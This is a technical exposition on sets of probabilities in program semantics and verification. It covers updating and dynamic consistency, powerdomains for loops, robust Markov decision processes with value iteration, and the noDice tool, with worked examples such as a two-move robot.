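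Dilation can be correct, though it looks absurd that every possible answer should destroy what we knew about a fair coin. Gong and Meng discuss a version due to Andrew Gelman in which X is a coin flip and Y records whether a boxer beats a wrestler. They leave open whether the flip and the fight are linked. Once a witness reports that the coin landed heads exactly if the boxer won, the probability of heads equals the probability that the boxer won. We know nothing about the fight, so the wide interval for heads is correct. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) still gives dilation as one reason to explore other update rules, including ones with the opposite effect.

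A bigger practical problem is that the generalised Bayes rule can leave the range of probabilities unchanged even after a lot of evidence. Suppose a coin has a fixed but completely unknown bias and lands heads in 90 of 100 flips. Every bias strictly between 0 and 1 gives this record a positive probability, so all of them stay in the set, and the lower and upper probabilities of heads on the next flip are still 0 and 1. Gong and Meng prove that this happens in general when the starting interval is completely uninformative. A narrower range doesn't help much. If a robot's chance of success is fixed somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9, a hundred successful moves leave that range unchanged.

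Learning from data requires favouring the distributions that predicted it well. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) studies a family of rules that runs from conditioning every distribution to conditioning only those under which the evidence was most likely. The rules that discard distributions can discard the true one after an unlucky run of data, so they do not guarantee soundness.

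### Plans that don't survive the evidence

Suppose the Monty Hall prize is £1,000, and after opening a door the host offers the player £600 to walk away. Before any door opens, the plan to switch has an expected value of £667, whatever q is, so it beats walking away. After door 2 or door 3 opens, the worst-case expected value of switching is only £500, so a player who always acts on the current worst case takes the £600. She can't follow the better plan, even though she can foresee this.

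*Dynamic consistency* rules this out by requiring that a plan preferred to another after every possible observation is also preferred beforehand. It always holds with a single distribution, because a plan's value beforehand is the average of its values afterwards. It can fail when plans are judged by their worst case over several distributions, because the worst case beforehand uses one distribution throughout, while the worst cases afterwards can use a different one for each observation.

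Grünwald and Halpern explain the conflict as a confusion between two games against a bookie. In one game, the bookie picks a distribution from the set before the evidence appears, and the initial plan is optimal from start to finish. In the other, he picks it after seeing the evidence, and conditioning is optimal. As in the matching game, the best choice depends on what the adversary knows. The host's habit is fixed before he opens a door, so the player should switch. If an adversary could set q after seeing which door had opened, £600 would be the better choice.

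In one of their examples, the best plan is to ignore the evidence. A part is good with probability 2/3, and a warning light may be connected to it in any way, or not at all. An inspector who guesses "good" regardless of the light is wrong with probability 1/3. But once the inspector sees the light, whether red or green, the probability that the part is good can be anything from 0 to 1. The response with the best worst case is then to flip a fair coin, which is wrong with probability 1/2.

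### Three remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to use only *rectangular* sets, a term that Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider used in 2003. A set is rectangular if it contains every distribution formed by taking the probabilities of the possible observations from one member and, for each observation, the conditional distribution from any member. The worst case beforehand can then be calculated by finding the worst case after each observation and then taking the worst case over observations, as in the backward calculation for upper expectations. Grünwald and Halpern prove that with a rectangular set, any plan that is optimal after every observation is also optimal beforehand. CP's bind produces rectangular sets when the evidence is the result of the first step.

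If a set isn't rectangular, one can add the missing combinations, but this may discard knowledge. In the Monty Hall problem, the enlarged set lets q be 1 after door 2 and 0 after door 3. It then contains a distribution in which the car is behind door 1 with probability 1/2, although we know the probability is 1/3. Switching guarantees only £500 from the start, so the player consistently takes the £600. For the warning light, the enlarged set contains every joint distribution, so even the 2/3 is lost. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) defines the enlarged set in a way that depends on how one divides up the possible evidence, so the modeller also has to know in advance what might be observed.

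Even a rectangular set can allow plans with poor actions if some distribution gives an observation probability zero. In an example from Grünwald and Halpern, X = 1 never occurs under the worst-case distribution. A plan can therefore include an action after X = 1 that is wrong with probability 3/5, when another is wrong with probability only 1/2, and its worst-case loss will be no higher.

The second remedy is to commit to the initial plan. This keeps the £667 without enlarging the set. But the plan has to be worked out in advance for every possible sequence of observations, since solving one step at a time could give a different answer. The plan also has to be enforced later, when a different action would have a better worst case, and it is only justified if the unknowns can't change in response to the evidence.

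*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Alex Appel and Vanessa Kosoy introduced in 2020, changes what an update has to remember. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe a version for finitely many outcomes. In place of distributions, the set contains *a-measures*, pairs (λμ, b) of a probability distribution μ scaled by a number λ ≥ 0 and an offset b ≥ 0. The value of a payoff f is

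λ · E_μ(f) + b,

and the worst case is the smallest such value over the set. An observation removes the outcomes it rules out from λμ, but adds what the plan would have earned in them to b.

For the £1,000 game, suppose the plan is to switch and the host opens door 2. If he had opened door 3, switching would have contributed £1,000 × 1/3 = £333, so the offset is £333 for every q. The rest of the distribution puts weight 1/3 on door 3 and q/3 on door 1.

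- Switching is worth £333 + £333 = £667 for every q.
- Walking away is worth £333 + £600 × (1 + q)/3, which is smallest at q = 0, where it is £533.

The player therefore keeps to the plan. Finally, the update rescales the set so that a constant payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a constant payoff of 1 is worth 1. This doesn't change which option is best, but the scores no longer bound the expected payoff given the evidence. Here switching scores £1,000, although it may win only half the time. The update also depends on the payoff and on the plan for branches that didn't happen, so two engineers with different requirements can't share an updated model.

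Aryal and colleagues show that the update reduces to Bayes' rule when there is no Knightian uncertainty. The update also creates no new vertices, so a program can store a finite list of them. In a test with Knightian uncertainty, their agent had lower worst-case regret than classical learning agents. However, they have implemented the agent only for simple problems in which the environment has no changing state.

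### Normalising is not associative

Updating complicates composition even when every probability is known. Suppose the Monty Hall host is fair, so that q is ½. The program places the car, lets the host open a door, and observes that the opened door is door 2. If we *normalise* (divide by the total probability) only at the end, the weights are 1/6 for door 1 and 1/3 for door 3, and switching wins with probability 2/3.

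We can also group the host's move with the observation and normalise that part first. If the car is behind door 1, the host opens door 2 with probability ½, which normalising raises to 1. If the car is behind door 3, the probability is already 1. The two positions now have equal weight, so switching wins with probability ½. Di Lavore, Román and Széles (2025) use this example in *Normalized Probabilistic Semantics is Not Associative* and interpret the second grouping as a different experiment, in which someone forces the host to open door 2.

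Let ★ stand for a failed observation. A normalised semantics would need a distributive law that turns a distribution on X and ★ into either a distribution on X or ★. Di Lavore and colleagues prove that only one such law exists, and it turns any positive chance of failure into certain failure. This is the black-hole equation again. They credit an equivalent result to Sokolova and Woracek (2018).

The main step of the proof compares two programs:

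| | With probability 2/3 | With probability 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| First program | x half the time, otherwise ★ | y |
| Second program | y half the time, otherwise ★ | x |

Both programs give x, y and ★ with probability 1/3 each, so a law would have to give them the same result. But if the law turned "x half the time, otherwise ★" into x, the first program would give x with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3. By naturality, the only other possible result is ★. The same argument works for every probability of failure strictly between 0 and 1.

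Di Lavore and colleagues use the failure of associativity, since both groupings can be used to answer sensible questions. Suppose a third of patients have an illness, and a test is positive for 3/4 of the ill and half of the healthy. A smudged result means "positive" with probability 3/4. Normalising at the end, known as Pearl's update, gives a probability of illness of 5/13 (about 38.5%). Normalising for each possible reading and then averaging, known as Jeffrey's update, gives 13/35 (about 37.1%). For verification, however, the answer mustn't depend on how engineers divide a program.

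### Keeping the weights until the end

The usual solution is to leave the results unnormalised. A failed observation removes probability, and the remaining weights, which may add up to less than 1, form a *subdistribution*. Subdistributions compose associatively, and normalising once at the end gives the conditional probabilities. Di Lavore and colleagues prove that normalising the running result after each step is also safe, as long as one starts from the beginning of the program. Normalising a component by itself before combining it with the rest causes the error.

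With nondeterminism, the missing weight also affects which choice is worst. In an example from Gürtler and Kaminski, a program flips a fair coin. On heads it returns "true" with probability 0.75. On tails an adversary picks one of two options:

| Option | Chance that the observation succeeds | Chance of "true" if it does | Chance of "true" for the whole program |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.75 ≈ 0.667 |
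| B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.37625 / 0.525 ≈ 0.717 |

An adversary who wants "true" from the whole program should pick option B, even though option A makes "true" ten times as likely within the tails branch. Most runs through B fail the observation, so runs that landed heads make up a larger share of those that remain. An engineer who normalised the tails branch and kept only its maximum of 0.5 would have discarded B. If heads gave "true" with probability 0.55, A would be the better choice. Gürtler and Kaminski cite a 2018 result by Olmedo and colleagues that rules defined piece by piece over a program, like those for weakest pre-expectations, can't be extended to handle conditioning and nondeterminism together.

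One can still work backwards by fixing a threshold t and checking whether the conditional probability of A given B can exceed it. Each run scores 1 − t if A and B both hold, −t if only B holds, and 0 if B fails. The conditional probability exceeds t for some distribution exactly when the upper expectation of this score is positive. For t = 0.7, option A scores −0.1 and option B scores −0.0325, so the adversary picks option B. Heads scores 0.05, so the average is 0.00875. This is positive, so the largest conditional probability is above 0.7. For t = 0.72, the average is −0.00175, so the largest conditional probability is below 0.72.

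## Extending to continuous states and unbounded running time

The methods so far mostly assume a finite list of outcomes and a process that stops after a known number of steps. But a robot's position is continuous, and a program that retries until it succeeds has no fixed running time. Credal sets can describe both, though some inferences that are automatic in finite models then need a proof.

### What breaks

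The worst case may exist only as a limit. Suppose a gripper can stop at any distance d from 0 to 10 cm above a hot plate. The heat does 10 − d units of damage, except at d = 0, where a contact switch turns the plate off and prevents any damage. The damage can come as close to 10 as we like but never equals 10. The bound of 10 is still sound, but the earlier proof that nearby credal sets have nearby upper expectations started from a distribution that attains the upper expectation, and here there isn't one.

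Choices can also be too irregular to average. In CP's bind, the chooser picks a distribution qₓ for each result x of the first step. If x is continuous, averaging these distributions requires an integral, which exists only if qₓ depends on x in a *measurable* way. Suppose x is uniform on [0, 1] and the chooser picks "true" or "false" for each x. If it picks "true" exactly when x is in a Vitali set, which is too irregular to have a length, then "true" has no probability.

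A modeller who bans such choosers must also show that the remaining ones can still achieve the worst case. In 1965, Kazimierz Kuratowski and Czesław Ryll-Nardzewski proved that a measurable choice exists if the options at each x form a non-empty closed set in a complete separable metric space, and this set varies measurably with x. To get a measurable *worst* choice, the modeller applies the theorem to the set of worst options at each x. That set is empty if no option is worst, which makes the measurability problem harder to solve.

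Loops cause the third problem, which is why ImP excludes them. Suppose a test starts with two working lamps. In each round, each lamp survives with probability ½, and then a new unknown bit, unrelated to the lamps, decides whether the test ends. If it ends after n rounds, the probabilities that two, one or no lamps still work are

4⁻ⁿ, 2 · 2⁻ⁿ(1 − 2⁻ⁿ) and (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)².

These points lie on the curve for two flips of a coin with unknown bias, so each is a vertex, and no finite list of points generates the set. The probability that no lamp works approaches 1 but never reaches it, and a test that never ends has no outcome.

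### Keeping the sets compact

One repair uses topology. A space is *compact* if, whenever a collection of open sets covers it, finitely many of those sets also cover it. A subset of the real line is compact exactly when it is closed and bounded. A space is *Hausdorff* if any two distinct points have open sets around them that don't overlap. A probability measure is *Radon* if the probability of any event is the supremum of the probabilities of the compact sets inside it. On a compact metric space, such as a closed interval, every ordinary probability distribution is Radon.

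Caprio and colleagues collect the facts that make compact metric spaces convenient. The probability measures on such a space form a compact space, and so does each credal set. For any continuous loss function, some distribution in the credal set therefore gives the highest expected loss. The credal sets also form a compact space under the Hausdorff distance, which helps in analyzing repeated processes. Suppose an update of credal sets is continuous, preserves inclusion, and keeps every set between a smallest set A and a largest set B. Repeating the update from A then converges to the smallest credal set that the update leaves unchanged, and repeating it from B converges to the largest.

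On an unbounded line, probability can move off to infinity, leaving no limiting distribution. This happens, for example, if a drone is certain to be n kilometres away after n hours. Caprio and colleagues note that their arguments about inclusion need only B to be compact, so a modeller can sometimes prove that the drift is bounded instead of bounding the whole space.

A cost with jumps can still be *lower semicontinuous*, which means that, for every r, the states where it exceeds r form an open set. Such a cost reaches its minimum on a compact set but may not reach its maximum. For example, the gripper's damage has a minimum of 0 at contact but no maximum. An engineer can make the maximum exist by setting the damage at contact to 10. This raises the cost at one point, so any upper bound on the new cost also holds for the old one.

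### A weak law for continuous spaces

On compact Hausdorff spaces, the *Vietoris monad*, which uses closed sets of values, replaces P, and the *Radon monad*, which uses Radon probability measures, replaces D. Plotkin's argument rules out a distributive law between them, but Alexandre Goy conjectured in his 2021 thesis that a weak distributive law exists.

Goubault-Larrecq proved in 2024 that such a law exists, as a special case of a much more general result. For demonic choice, his law takes a probability measure μ on compact sets and returns every measure ν on points such that, for every open set U,

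ν(U) ≥ μ(the compact sets that lie entirely inside U).

He had constructed this map in *On the Preservation of Projective Limits by Functors* (2024). For example, suppose a sensor reports a range that certainly contains the distance to an obstacle. It reports 2 to 4 metres with probability ½, and 3 to 6 metres with probability ½. The obstacle is then less than 5 metres away with probability at least ½, because the first range lies entirely below 5. The smallest possible expected distance is ½ × 2 + ½ × 3 = 2.5 metres.

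The second calculation works in general. To find the lower expectation of a cost h, take the minimum of h over each compact set and integrate these minima with respect to μ. If h is lower semicontinuous, the minima are too, so the integral exists without a measurable choice of a point from each set. Goubault-Larrecq recovers the set of measures from these lower expectations. He uses a minimax theorem to determine how open sets behave under this recovery, which lets him verify the three conditions for a weak law.

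The kind of nondeterminism affects which spaces the law covers and what a modeller has to prove about each uncertain step f:

| Choice | Spaces covered | Condition on f, for every open set U of distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Demonic | All topological spaces | The states x where all of f(x) lies in U form an open set |
| Angelic | Certain families, such as locally compact spaces | The states x where some of f(x) lies in U form an open set |
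| Both | Mainly stably compact spaces, which include all compact Hausdorff spaces | Both conditions |

The difference matters for controllers with thresholds. Suppose a vehicle brakes if an obstacle is less than 5 metres away and otherwise keeps going, so the step is discontinuous at 5 metres. If the modeller allows both actions, and any mixture of them, at exactly 5 metres, the step meets the demonic condition. The extra options can only loosen a worst-case bound, so the change is sound. The step still fails the angelic condition, because the set of distances at which braking is possible now includes 5 metres and so isn't open.

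### When such laws exist

Aristote independently found the law for Radon measures, deriving it from a general test for monotone laws, such as the law that leads to convex sets. For a monotone law to exist over the Vietoris monad, the other monad must preserve *open maps*, the continuous functions that send open sets to open sets. If the Vietoris monad excludes the empty set, the other monad only has to preserve surjective open maps.

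The Radon monad fails the first version of the test. The inclusion of a single point in a two-point space is open, but the induced map on distributions is not, because it sends a single point into the interval [0, 1], where single points aren't open. This inclusion isn't surjective, so it is no longer a counterexample once the empty set is excluded. Aristote proves that the Radon monad then has exactly one monotone law. This also resolves an apparent conflict with his impossibility proof, from which Goubault-Larrecq had concluded that his own law was probably not monotone. The proof applies only when the empty set is included, and Goubault-Larrecq's sets are never empty.

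Such laws seem to be rare outside ordinary sets and compact Hausdorff spaces. Aristote applied the test to several kinds of algebra, including sets with weighted averages, and every combination he tried failed. In particular, the monad of convex subsets has no monotone weak law over itself, so this method can't add a second layer of nondeterminism, such as another player's choices, to convex sets.

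Aristote reports a 2026 proof by Sergey Goncharov and colleagues that, for ordinary sets, each monad in a large class that includes D has at most one weak law with the powerset monad. The law that leads to convex sets is therefore the only weak law DP ⇒ PD, monotone or not.

### Loops as least fixed points

Another repair relies on order instead of compactness of the state space. *Domain theory* treats a program as giving more information as it runs. A program that hasn't finished is represented by a subdistribution, whose missing weight is the probability that there is no result yet. One subdistribution is below another if it gives every outcome at most as much probability. A loop starts with no information, each round adds some, and the limit is the least fixed point of the loop's equation. *Mixed powerdomains* combine this order with convex sets. Michael Mislove developed them, as did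 Regina Tix, Klaus Keimel and Gordon Plotkin in 2009. Keimel and Plotkin later proved their duality for program steps in the same setting.

Consider an app that tries to send a message. Each attempt succeeds with probability ½. After a failure, an unknown network rule either lets the app try again or leaves it waiting forever. Let u be the largest probability of success and l the smallest. Waiting forever succeeds with probability 0, so

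u = ½ + ½ · max(u, 0) and l = ½ + ½ · min(l, 0).

Starting from 0 and applying the first equation repeatedly gives ½, ¾, ⅞ and so on, with limit 1. The second gives ½ after one step and stays there. Taking the least solution matters for a loop that does nothing forever, because its equation is u = u, which every number solves, and the correct answer is 0.

There are three mixed powerdomains. The angelic one adds every smaller subdistribution to a set, so only the set's upper end is informative. The demonic one adds every larger subdistribution, so only the lower end is informative. The third, also called mixed, keeps both ends. The table shows the sets of success probabilities for the app and two simpler programs.

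| Program | Angelic | Demonic | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app | 0 to 1 | ½ to 1 | ½ to 1 |
| Retries until it succeeds | 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tries once and waits forever if it fails | 0 to ½ | ½ to 1 | ½ |

In the angelic version, the app is equivalent to a program that always succeeds in the end, while in the demonic version it is equivalent to one that tries only once. An engineer needs only the demonic version to guarantee delivery, but needs the angelic or mixed version to limit the probability of a bad result.

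Stopping the calculation early gives a safe lower bound but not a safe upper bound, because the approximations approach the answer from below. Suppose each round of a loop crashes with probability 0.01, succeeds with probability 0.49 and otherwise repeats. The probability of a crash within three rounds is 0.0175, while the true value is 0.02. Adding the 0.125 probability that the loop is still running gives an upper bound of 0.1425, which is sound but loose. A better method is to find a number c that satisfies 0.01 + 0.5c ≤ c. Any such c is an upper bound on the least fixed point, which is the crash probability, and c = 0.02 works.

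### Connecting the sets to real schedulers

A powerdomain assigns sets to programs by equations, but someone verifying a program wants to know what can happen when it runs. Neves proves that the two agree for a small concurrent language. Its programs consist of basic steps, sequencing, if-then-else, while-loops, probabilistic and nondeterministic choice, and parallel composition. Parallel programs share memory and take turns running one step at a time. The scheduler also chooses which program runs next, and its choices can depend on the whole history and be random.

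There are two kinds of basic property. The first is that, under some scheduler, the program finishes in U with probability greater than p, where U is any set of final states. The second is that this holds under every scheduler. The *adequacy theorem* states that a program has such a property exactly when its set in the powerdomain has it. The angelic version covers the first kind, the demonic version the second, and the mixed version both. For the second kind, Neves considers only schedulers that never refuse to choose a next step.

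The hardest part of the proof shows that if the probability of finishing in U eventually exceeds p under every scheduler, then some fixed number of steps is enough for all of them. This is surprising because there are uncountably many schedulers. Neves compares the result to König's lemma, by which a tree with finite branching and no infinite path has a longest path. The result requires the program to have finitely many options at each step. If a scheduler could pick any whole number and the program then counted down from it, every run would finish, but no fixed number of steps would be enough for all runs.

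The theorem gives a verifier a search procedure, provided that the basic steps are computable and use rational probabilities, and that conditions and membership of U are decidable. The possible results after n steps form a convex set with finitely many generators, which a computer can list for each n in turn. If the property holds, the search eventually confirms it. For the app, "some scheduler gives success a probability above 0.9" becomes true after four attempts, when the largest probability is 0.9375. If the property is false, the search may run forever. The search also can't confirm the true property "every scheduler gives success a probability of at least ½", because the method covers only strict inequalities.

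These properties give lower bounds on probabilities, so to show that a crash has probability less than 0.01, a verifier can prove that the program finishes safely with probability above 0.99 under every scheduler. This works only if the program nearly always finishes.

Neves also proves that one program has every property of another exactly when the first program's set is at least as high as the second's in the powerdomain's order. Two programs with the same set are therefore interchangeable when they run alone, but not always when they run in parallel with others. For example, starting from x = 1, adding 1 twice and adding 2 once both give 3. If another program doubles x in parallel, the single addition can give 4 or 6, but the two additions can also give 5, because the doubling may happen between them. Neves therefore first represents each program by a tree of its steps, called a *resumption*,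 then combines these trees for parallel composition, and finally removes the intermediate steps.

### Choosing a model

A *finite abstraction* divides the continuous states into finitely many cells. To keep it sound, the modeller must prove that whenever the real system can move from a state in cell C by a distribution q, the probabilities that q gives to the cells belong to the credal set for C. Each cell's cost must also be at least the cost of every state in it. Then, by induction on the number of steps, the worst case from a cell is at least as bad as the worst case from any of its states.

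Suppose a robot at position x, between 0 and 1, slips with probability 0.1 + 0.2x. Dividing the positions into two equal cells gives slip probabilities of 0.1 to 0.2 in the first cell and 0.2 to 0.3 in the second. Using only the first cell's midpoint probability, 0.15, is unsound because the robot slips with probability 0.2 at x = 0.5. Using the full ranges is sound, but the resulting bound may be loose because the model allows a different position within the cell at every visit. Smaller cells tighten the bound but take more computation.

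A compact model does not need cells, but the modeller must prove continuity. They must also show that the process stays in a compact region, or add an outcome for leaving it. Each step's credal set must be closed and convex and meet the condition for the relevant kind of choice. The cost must be continuous, or semicontinuous in the direction the bound requires.

A domain-theoretic model suits programs with loops and discrete data. The modeller must show that each step offers finitely many options, or at least a compact set of them. The modeller can leave unfinished runs out of a lower bound, but an upper bound must include them or come from an inequality like the one for c. Neves's theorem covers only discrete states and steps with finitely many outcomes, so it doesn't apply to a robot with a continuous position.

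These models also differ in how they handle components side by side. A finite abstraction can use any of the finite methods, including named unknowns. A position within a cell can change at every step, though, so it needs a new name each time.

The compact and domain-theoretic monads are not commutative, because the counterexample with a fair coin and an unknown bit exists in both. In a compact model, two complete runs can still be paired by taking either all joint measures with the given marginals or the closed convex hull of the independent products, since both sets are compact. Neves's language has parallel composition, but its scheduler's choices can depend on every component, as in probabilistic automata, so its bounds may be loose in the same way.

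## Proving a bound: algorithms, tools and a worked example

A finite model of a robot or a protocol often gives only a range for each transition probability. Planners call such a model an *interval Markov decision process*. In each state an agent chooses an action, and the probability of moving to each next state s′ has a lower limit l(s′) and an upper limit h(s′). Nature, the adversary from the earlier planning examples, picks the actual probabilities within these limits. To check a fixed design, we give the agent only one action in each state.

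### Robust value iteration

Suppose that action a in state s earns a reward r(s, a), and that a discount factor γ below 1 reduces the weight of rewards with every step. Let Vₙ(s) be the total that the agent can guarantee over n steps from s, with V₀ = 0. Working backwards, as with lower expectations, gives

Vₙ₊₁(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ · min_p Σ p(s′) · Vₙ(s′) ],

where p ranges over all distributions within the limits for s and a.

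The inner minimum is a linear programming problem, but a greedy rule solves it without a solver:

1. Give every next state its lower limit.
2. Sort the next states from the lowest value of Vₙ to the highest.
3. Hand out the remaining probability in that order, filling each state to its upper limit before moving on.

For example, suppose a parcel can end in three states:

| Next state | Value | Limits | After step 1 | After step 3 |
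|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | 0 | 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Delayed | 6 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Delivered | 10 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The lower limits add up to 0.65, which leaves 0.35 to assign. Assigning 0.15 of this to "lost" and the other 0.20 to "delayed" gives the worst expected value, 0.3 × 6 + 0.5 × 10 = 6.8. Using the lower limit for every state would give 5.6, which is sound but loose because those probabilities don't add up to 1.

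The rule works because of an exchange argument. If a distribution leaves a worse state below its upper limit and a better state above its lower limit, moving probability from the better state to the worse one lowers the expected value. Only the greedy distribution allows no such move, apart from ties. Every state and action uses the same values Vₙ, so a program needs to sort the states only once per round.

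Repeating the update makes the values converge to a fixed point, as *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains. Each round multiplies the largest possible error by γ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, no value exceeds 10, and 66 rounds bring the error below 0.01. If γ is 0.99, getting below 0.01 takes 917 rounds.

If rewards or costs are non-negative, values that start from 0 approach the limit from below, as they did for loops. Stopping early therefore gives a lower bound, which is safe for rewards but not for costs that nature maximises. For costs, one can start from the largest cost per step divided by 1 − γ. The values then fall towards the limit, so every round gives a sound upper bound.

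### What rectangularity buys

The update lets nature choose separately for each state and action, so it is exact for rectangular sets of models. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) also covers a weaker condition, *s-rectangularity*, under which nature still chooses separately for each state, but its choices for the actions in one state can be linked.

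A small example in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows how such a link can improve the guarantee. From a starting state, one action leads to a good state with probability p and otherwise to a bad one, and the other action reverses these probabilities. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives 0, and both lead back to the start. Suppose p could be anything from 0 to 1. If p can differ between the actions, both lead to the bad state in the worst case, so the agent can't guarantee any reward. If both actions share one p, an agent that flips a fair coin to choose between them reaches the good state half the time, whatever p is. With γ = 0.9, this guarantees an expected discounted total of about 2.37. The agent has to randomise to get this guarantee, and Grand-Clément notes that random decisions can be hard to explain to practitioners, for instance when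 the actions are medical treatments.

For interval models, the calculation is now known to be *strongly polynomial*, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations is polynomial in the size of the model and does not depend on how many digits its probabilities have. The 2026 results concern *robust policy iteration*, which alternates between finding the worst case for the current policy and improving the policy's actions. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs*, proved that it is strongly polynomial at a fixed discount factor if every probability may differ from an estimate by up to a given amount. Asadi (2026), in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lₚ Uncertainty Sets*, extended this to sets that limit the total of these differences, and found hardness results for some other ways of measuring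 them. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, then covered arbitrary intervals.

Zhong and Ye also identify obstacles to extending such results. If the limits can be any linear constraints, a strongly polynomial algorithm would also yield one for linear programming, and whether linear programming has such an algorithm has been an open question for decades. If the discount factor can vary with the input, a compact and exact linear program for the optimal values would give a fast algorithm for *parity games*, and finding one is another long-standing open problem. Under s-rectangularity, a model with only rational numbers can have an irrational optimal value, so no linear program with rational coefficients can represent it exactly.

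Without rectangularity, one unknown can appear in many states, and exact bounds become hard to compute even for a fixed policy. Suppose a process picks a random clause, such as "x or not y", from a logical formula and checks its variables one by one. Every state that checks x finds it true with the same unknown probability. If no clause mentions a variable twice, the chance of ending with a satisfied clause is linear in each unknown, so it reaches its maximum with every unknown at 0 or 1. That maximum is 1 exactly when some assignment satisfies the whole formula. An algorithm for exact bounds would therefore solve the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete.

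Robust value iteration is still sound for such a model, but its bound may be loose. For example, every assignment satisfies exactly three of the four clauses "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y", so the true maximum is 0.75. Value iteration returns 1 because it lets x be true in one state and false in another.

### The two-move robot under four readings

Liell-Cock and Staton's robot, which tries twice to move forward, is a small interval model in which each move succeeds with probability between 0.6 and 0.9. The costs and bounds below are not in their paper, but you can check the bounds by hand. Let P₁ be the probability that the robot ends in the middle of the road and P₂ the probability that it crosses. Suppose that fetching it from the middle costs £1.50, a crossing costs £1 in wear, and staying on the near side costs nothing. The expected cost in pounds is 1.5·P₁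 + P₂, and we want its largest possible value.

Let p be the chance that the first move succeeds. Let q be the chance that the second move succeeds from the near side, and r the chance that it succeeds from the middle. Then

P₁ = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)q and P₂ = p·r.

If the adversary can react to position, p, q and r can all differ. From the middle, the expected cost is 1.5(1 − r) + r = 1.5 − 0.5r, which is largest at r = 0.6, where it is £1.20. From the near side, it is 1.5q, which is largest at q = 0.9, where it is £1.35. Before the first move, it is 1.20p + 1.35(1 − p) = 1.35 − 0.15p, which is largest at p = 0.6, where it is £1.26.

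**Two separate unknowns.** Each move has its own chance of success, but the second move's chance can't depend on where the robot stands, so r = q. The cost becomes 1.5p + 1.5q − 2pq. This is linear in p and q separately, so we only need to check the ends of their ranges. The cost is £1.08 if both are 0.6 or both are 0.9, and £1.17 if one is 0.6 and the other 0.9.

With **one fixed unknown bias**, both moves have the same chance of success, so p = q = r. The cost is 3p − 2p², which equals 1.125 − 2(p − 0.75)². The maximum is £1.125, at p = 0.75, which is in the interior of the range.

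When both moves share one two-valued unknown, a single Knightian choice sets both to 0.6 or both to 0.9. The cost is 1.8 − 0.72 = £1.08 at 0.6 and 2.7 − 1.62 = £1.08 at 0.9.

| Reading | Largest expected cost | Smallest chance of crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts to position | £1.26 | 0.36 |
| Two separate unknowns | £1.17 | 0.36 |
| One fixed unknown bias | £1.125 | 0.36 |
| One shared two-valued unknown | £1.08 | 0.36 |

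The last model is unsound for a robot whose true chance of success is 0.75. It is also misleading, because its smallest and largest expected costs are both £1.08. An engineer would see no uncertainty in that figure and would approve the robot for a budget of £1.10, which the robot exceeds.

The chance of crossing is p·r in every reading. It rises with both p and r, so its minimum is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which is possible in all four readings. If the probability in a requirement only rises or only falls as each unknown increases, as it does here, the modeller doesn't have to decide which reading is right.

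Finite models can get close to the bound for a fixed bias by splitting the bias's range. For example, nature first chooses one of the ranges 0.6 to 0.7, 0.7 to 0.8 and 0.8 to 0.9, and then chooses a separate chance within that range for each move. The true bias lies in one of the three ranges, so the model is sound. In the worst case, one move has a chance of 0.7 and the other 0.8, and the cost is 1.05 + 1.20 − 1.12 = £1.13.

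Robust value iteration over two moves gives £1.26. It would give the same figure if the chance of success depended only on the place, but the true maximum would then be £1.215. Grand-Clément treats a problem with a deadline as having a separate copy of every state for each period, so the chance of success at the kerb can differ between the two moves.

### noDice: from a program to a decision process

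Writing an interval model by hand takes a long time if it has millions of states. In noDice, an engineer writes a short program with coin flips, nondeterministic flips and observations, and the tool finds the largest probability that the program returns a given value. Gürtler and Kaminski do this in four stages:

1. They compile the program into two logical formulas about its flips, one for the result and one for whether every observation succeeds. A list records the order of the flips and which of them are nondeterministic.
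2. They store each formula as a *binary decision diagram*, a graph that tests one flip at a time and merges parts that lead to the same answers.
3. They combine the two diagrams into one whose endpoints are the possible results and a further endpoint for a failed observation.
4. They turn each test into a state of a decision process. A coin flip moves at random, and a nondeterministic flip becomes a choice. A search by bisection then finds the largest conditional probability to within 10⁻⁶.

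They prove that the maximum over the decision process equals the maximum over all distributions the program allows. The diagrams must test the flips in program order, since a nondeterministic flip can depend on what came before it.

One of their small programs shows how strong this adversary is. It flips a coin x that is true (heads) with probability 2/3, makes a nondeterministic choice y, and observes that at least one of the two is true. If y can't depend on x, the largest chance that both are true given this observation is 2/3, reached when y is always true. In noDice the largest chance is 1, because the adversary can make y true after heads and false after tails. The observation then fails after tails, so conditioning removes those runs and leaves only runs where both are true. If the program makes the choice before the coin flip, the maximum is 2/3 again.

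One extra coin flip is enough to encode the robot's cost in noDice. At the end of the run, the program returns "true" with probability 1 if the robot is in the middle, 2/3 if it is on the far side and 0 if it is on the near side. These probabilities are the costs divided by £1.50. The largest chance of "true" is 0.84, so the largest expected cost is 0.84 × £1.50 = £1.26. The smallest chance of crossing is 1 minus the largest chance of not crossing, which gives 1 − 0.64 = 0.36.

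Gürtler and Kaminski compared their prototype with Storm, an established model checker. They gave Storm a direct encoding of each problem, tried several of its settings and kept the best. The sizes are numbers of states.

| Benchmark | noDice | Storm | Size in noDice | Size in Storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle on a runway, 45 positions | 1.5 s | 8.7 s | 2,200 | 1.0 million |
| Collecting 10 coupons from unknown bowls | 7.4 s | 25.9 s | 39,000 | 4.8 million |
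| Satisfiability, all 40 variables nondeterministic | 19.7 s | over 20 min | 47,000 | 1.2 × 10¹³ |
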